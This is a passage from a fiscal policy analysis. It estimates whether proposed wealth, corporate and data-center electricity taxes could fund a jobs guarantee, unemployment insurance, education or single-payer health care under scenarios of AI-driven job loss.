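
- The wealth tax could cover most versions of a jobs guarantee, though in the low case it would fall just short of the cheapest. It would cover at most 41% of the cheapest single-payer design, or 53% with the higher rate that such a program would trigger.

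- A 28% corporate rate could pay for education and unemployment insurance together, even at the high estimates.

- The minimum tax or the capital gains tax could pay for free community college, but only at the high estimates.

- An electricity tax would need a rate of about 3.6 cents to pay for free community college in 2026. To pay for the cheapest single-payer design in 2030, it would need $2.31 per kilowatt-hour, about 28 times what Epoch AI's model data center pays for power. No data center would operate at that price.

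If the courts struck down the wealth tax, the other taxes would raise $82–246 billion. That would probably pay for education and unemployment insurance, but not for a national jobs guarantee.

Single payer would need a broad tax to replace the premiums that people and employers would no longer pay. Warren's 2019 health plan would have required employers to send the government most of what they were spending on coverage, which she expected to raise $8.8 trillion over ten years. Her AI article doesn't mention such a charge. Without one, the taxes in the table can't pay for the health program she describes, however well AI companies do.

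### If AI displaces few workers

In this case, unemployment claims would stay close to CBO's forecast, and a jobs guarantee open only to the unemployed would stay fairly small. The cost of health care and education would hardly change.

The effect on revenue depends on why few people lose their jobs. AI might make workers more productive without replacing them. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, Yale Budget Lab, 2026) estimates that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030 under existing law. That much would more than cover the high estimates for education and unemployment insurance without any new tax. The gain would be smaller if more of the income went to owners, as *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (Axios, 2026) explains.

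If AI instead falls short of expectations, share prices would fall, and a 10% drop in the largest fortunes would reduce wealth tax revenue by more than $50 billion a year. Electricity tax revenue would fall less as long as data centers kept running, but it is too small to make up the difference.

### If AI displaces five million workers

Suppose five million people who earn $80,000 each lose their jobs and stay out of work for a year. With CBO's labor force of 172 million, unemployment would rise from 4.6% to 7.5%. The first-year cost to the budget would be roughly as follows:

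1. Each worker and employer would stop paying $12,240 in payroll tax, and the worker would stop paying about $8,000 in income tax. For five million people, that is $101 billion.

2. At the current average of $471 a week for 26 weeks, unemployment benefits would cost $61 billion.

3. Employers would save $400 billion in wages. If half of that became taxable profit, the corporate tax would recover $42 billion.

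The net cost is $120 billion. A one-cent electricity tax would cover about nine days of that cost. Under the reform Warren cosponsored, workers could collect benefits for the whole year. If workers received $900 a week, the benefits would cost $234 billion and the net cost would rise to $293 billion.

A jobs guarantee could hire all five million for about $254 billion. Most of them would then stop collecting unemployment benefits, so the two costs shouldn't be added together.

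The example is deliberately simple and leaves out the health coverage that workers would lose and the spending cuts that would put other people out of work. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* also warns that replacing highly paid white-collar workers would have a disproportionately large effect on revenue. If the lost jobs paid $160,000, the loss in the first step would more than double, because income tax rates rise with pay.

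But an economy where AI can do that much work might grow quickly. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* considers four scenarios, and the one with the fastest growth also has permanent job losses. That growth could eventually pay for a lot, but the government would owe benefits within weeks of a layoff.

The effect on Social Security would take longer to appear. Reason (2026) notes that job losses reduce payroll taxes now and benefits later, while higher wages for people who keep their jobs eventually raise benefits. If AI also helps people live longer, retirees will collect benefits for more years.

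The wealth tax is the only large tax on Warren's list that would probably raise more money if AI replaced five million workers, because AI that capable should make its owners richer. That is a better argument for the tax than the one she gives, which is mostly about fairness.

### Earmark the money, save it or pay it out

Congress could earmark the revenue, or reserve it for a named purpose. Representative Casar wants to earmark the revenue from his AI tax because this "ties the solution directly to the problem", Common Dreams reported. Earmarking also lets voters see what a new tax pays for, which makes it easier to pass and harder to repeal.

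Earmarking a tax works badly when the need it funds can grow much faster than its revenue. In The American Prospect, Casar proposes adjusting the tax rate to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. His model is the Universal Service Fund, which charges telecom companies a fee to subsidize phone and internet service. If Congress used an electricity tax this way, hiring five million people in 2030 would require a rate of 39 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly eight times the level at which the tax starts to do serious harm.

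Unemployment insurance already has an earmarked payroll tax, but that tax has not been enough in a crisis. Benefits during the pandemic came to about $900 billion, over $700 billion of it federal, according to *Funding the Administration of Unemployment Benefits* (2026) from AEI, a conservative think tank. Being able to draw on general revenue is useful in an emergency, since the alternative would have been to raise taxes on employers or cut benefits during a slump. AEI objects that general revenue has increasingly paid for such emergency benefits.

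A fund would let Congress collect money before the damage occurs. If a one-cent tax raised an average of $5 billion a year, the fund would hold $25 billion after five years, enough to pay benefits for about 11 weeks in the five-million-job example under current rules. A wealth tax could fill a fund much faster. Keeping the money saved would be difficult, though, because federal trust funds normally lend their balances to the Treasury. If Congress responds by spending more elsewhere, the Treasury will have to borrow to repay the fund.

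Direct payments would be the simplest to run and would reach the new graduates and underpaid workers whom unemployment insurance misses. But a one-cent electricity tax would raise only enough to give each of 340 million people about $9 in 2026. Even the wealth tax would fund only about $1,800 per person a year, which would help a low-income family but do little for someone who had lost an $80,000 salary.

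The electricity tax best suits a program with a steady cost that Congress can limit, such as apprenticeship grants. Unemployment benefits should draw on general revenue when earmarked money runs out. Congress would be wise to hold the wealth tax's first few years of revenue in a fund until the Supreme Court rules on the tax, because it might have to refund the money and couldn't easily take back a health plan or a job.
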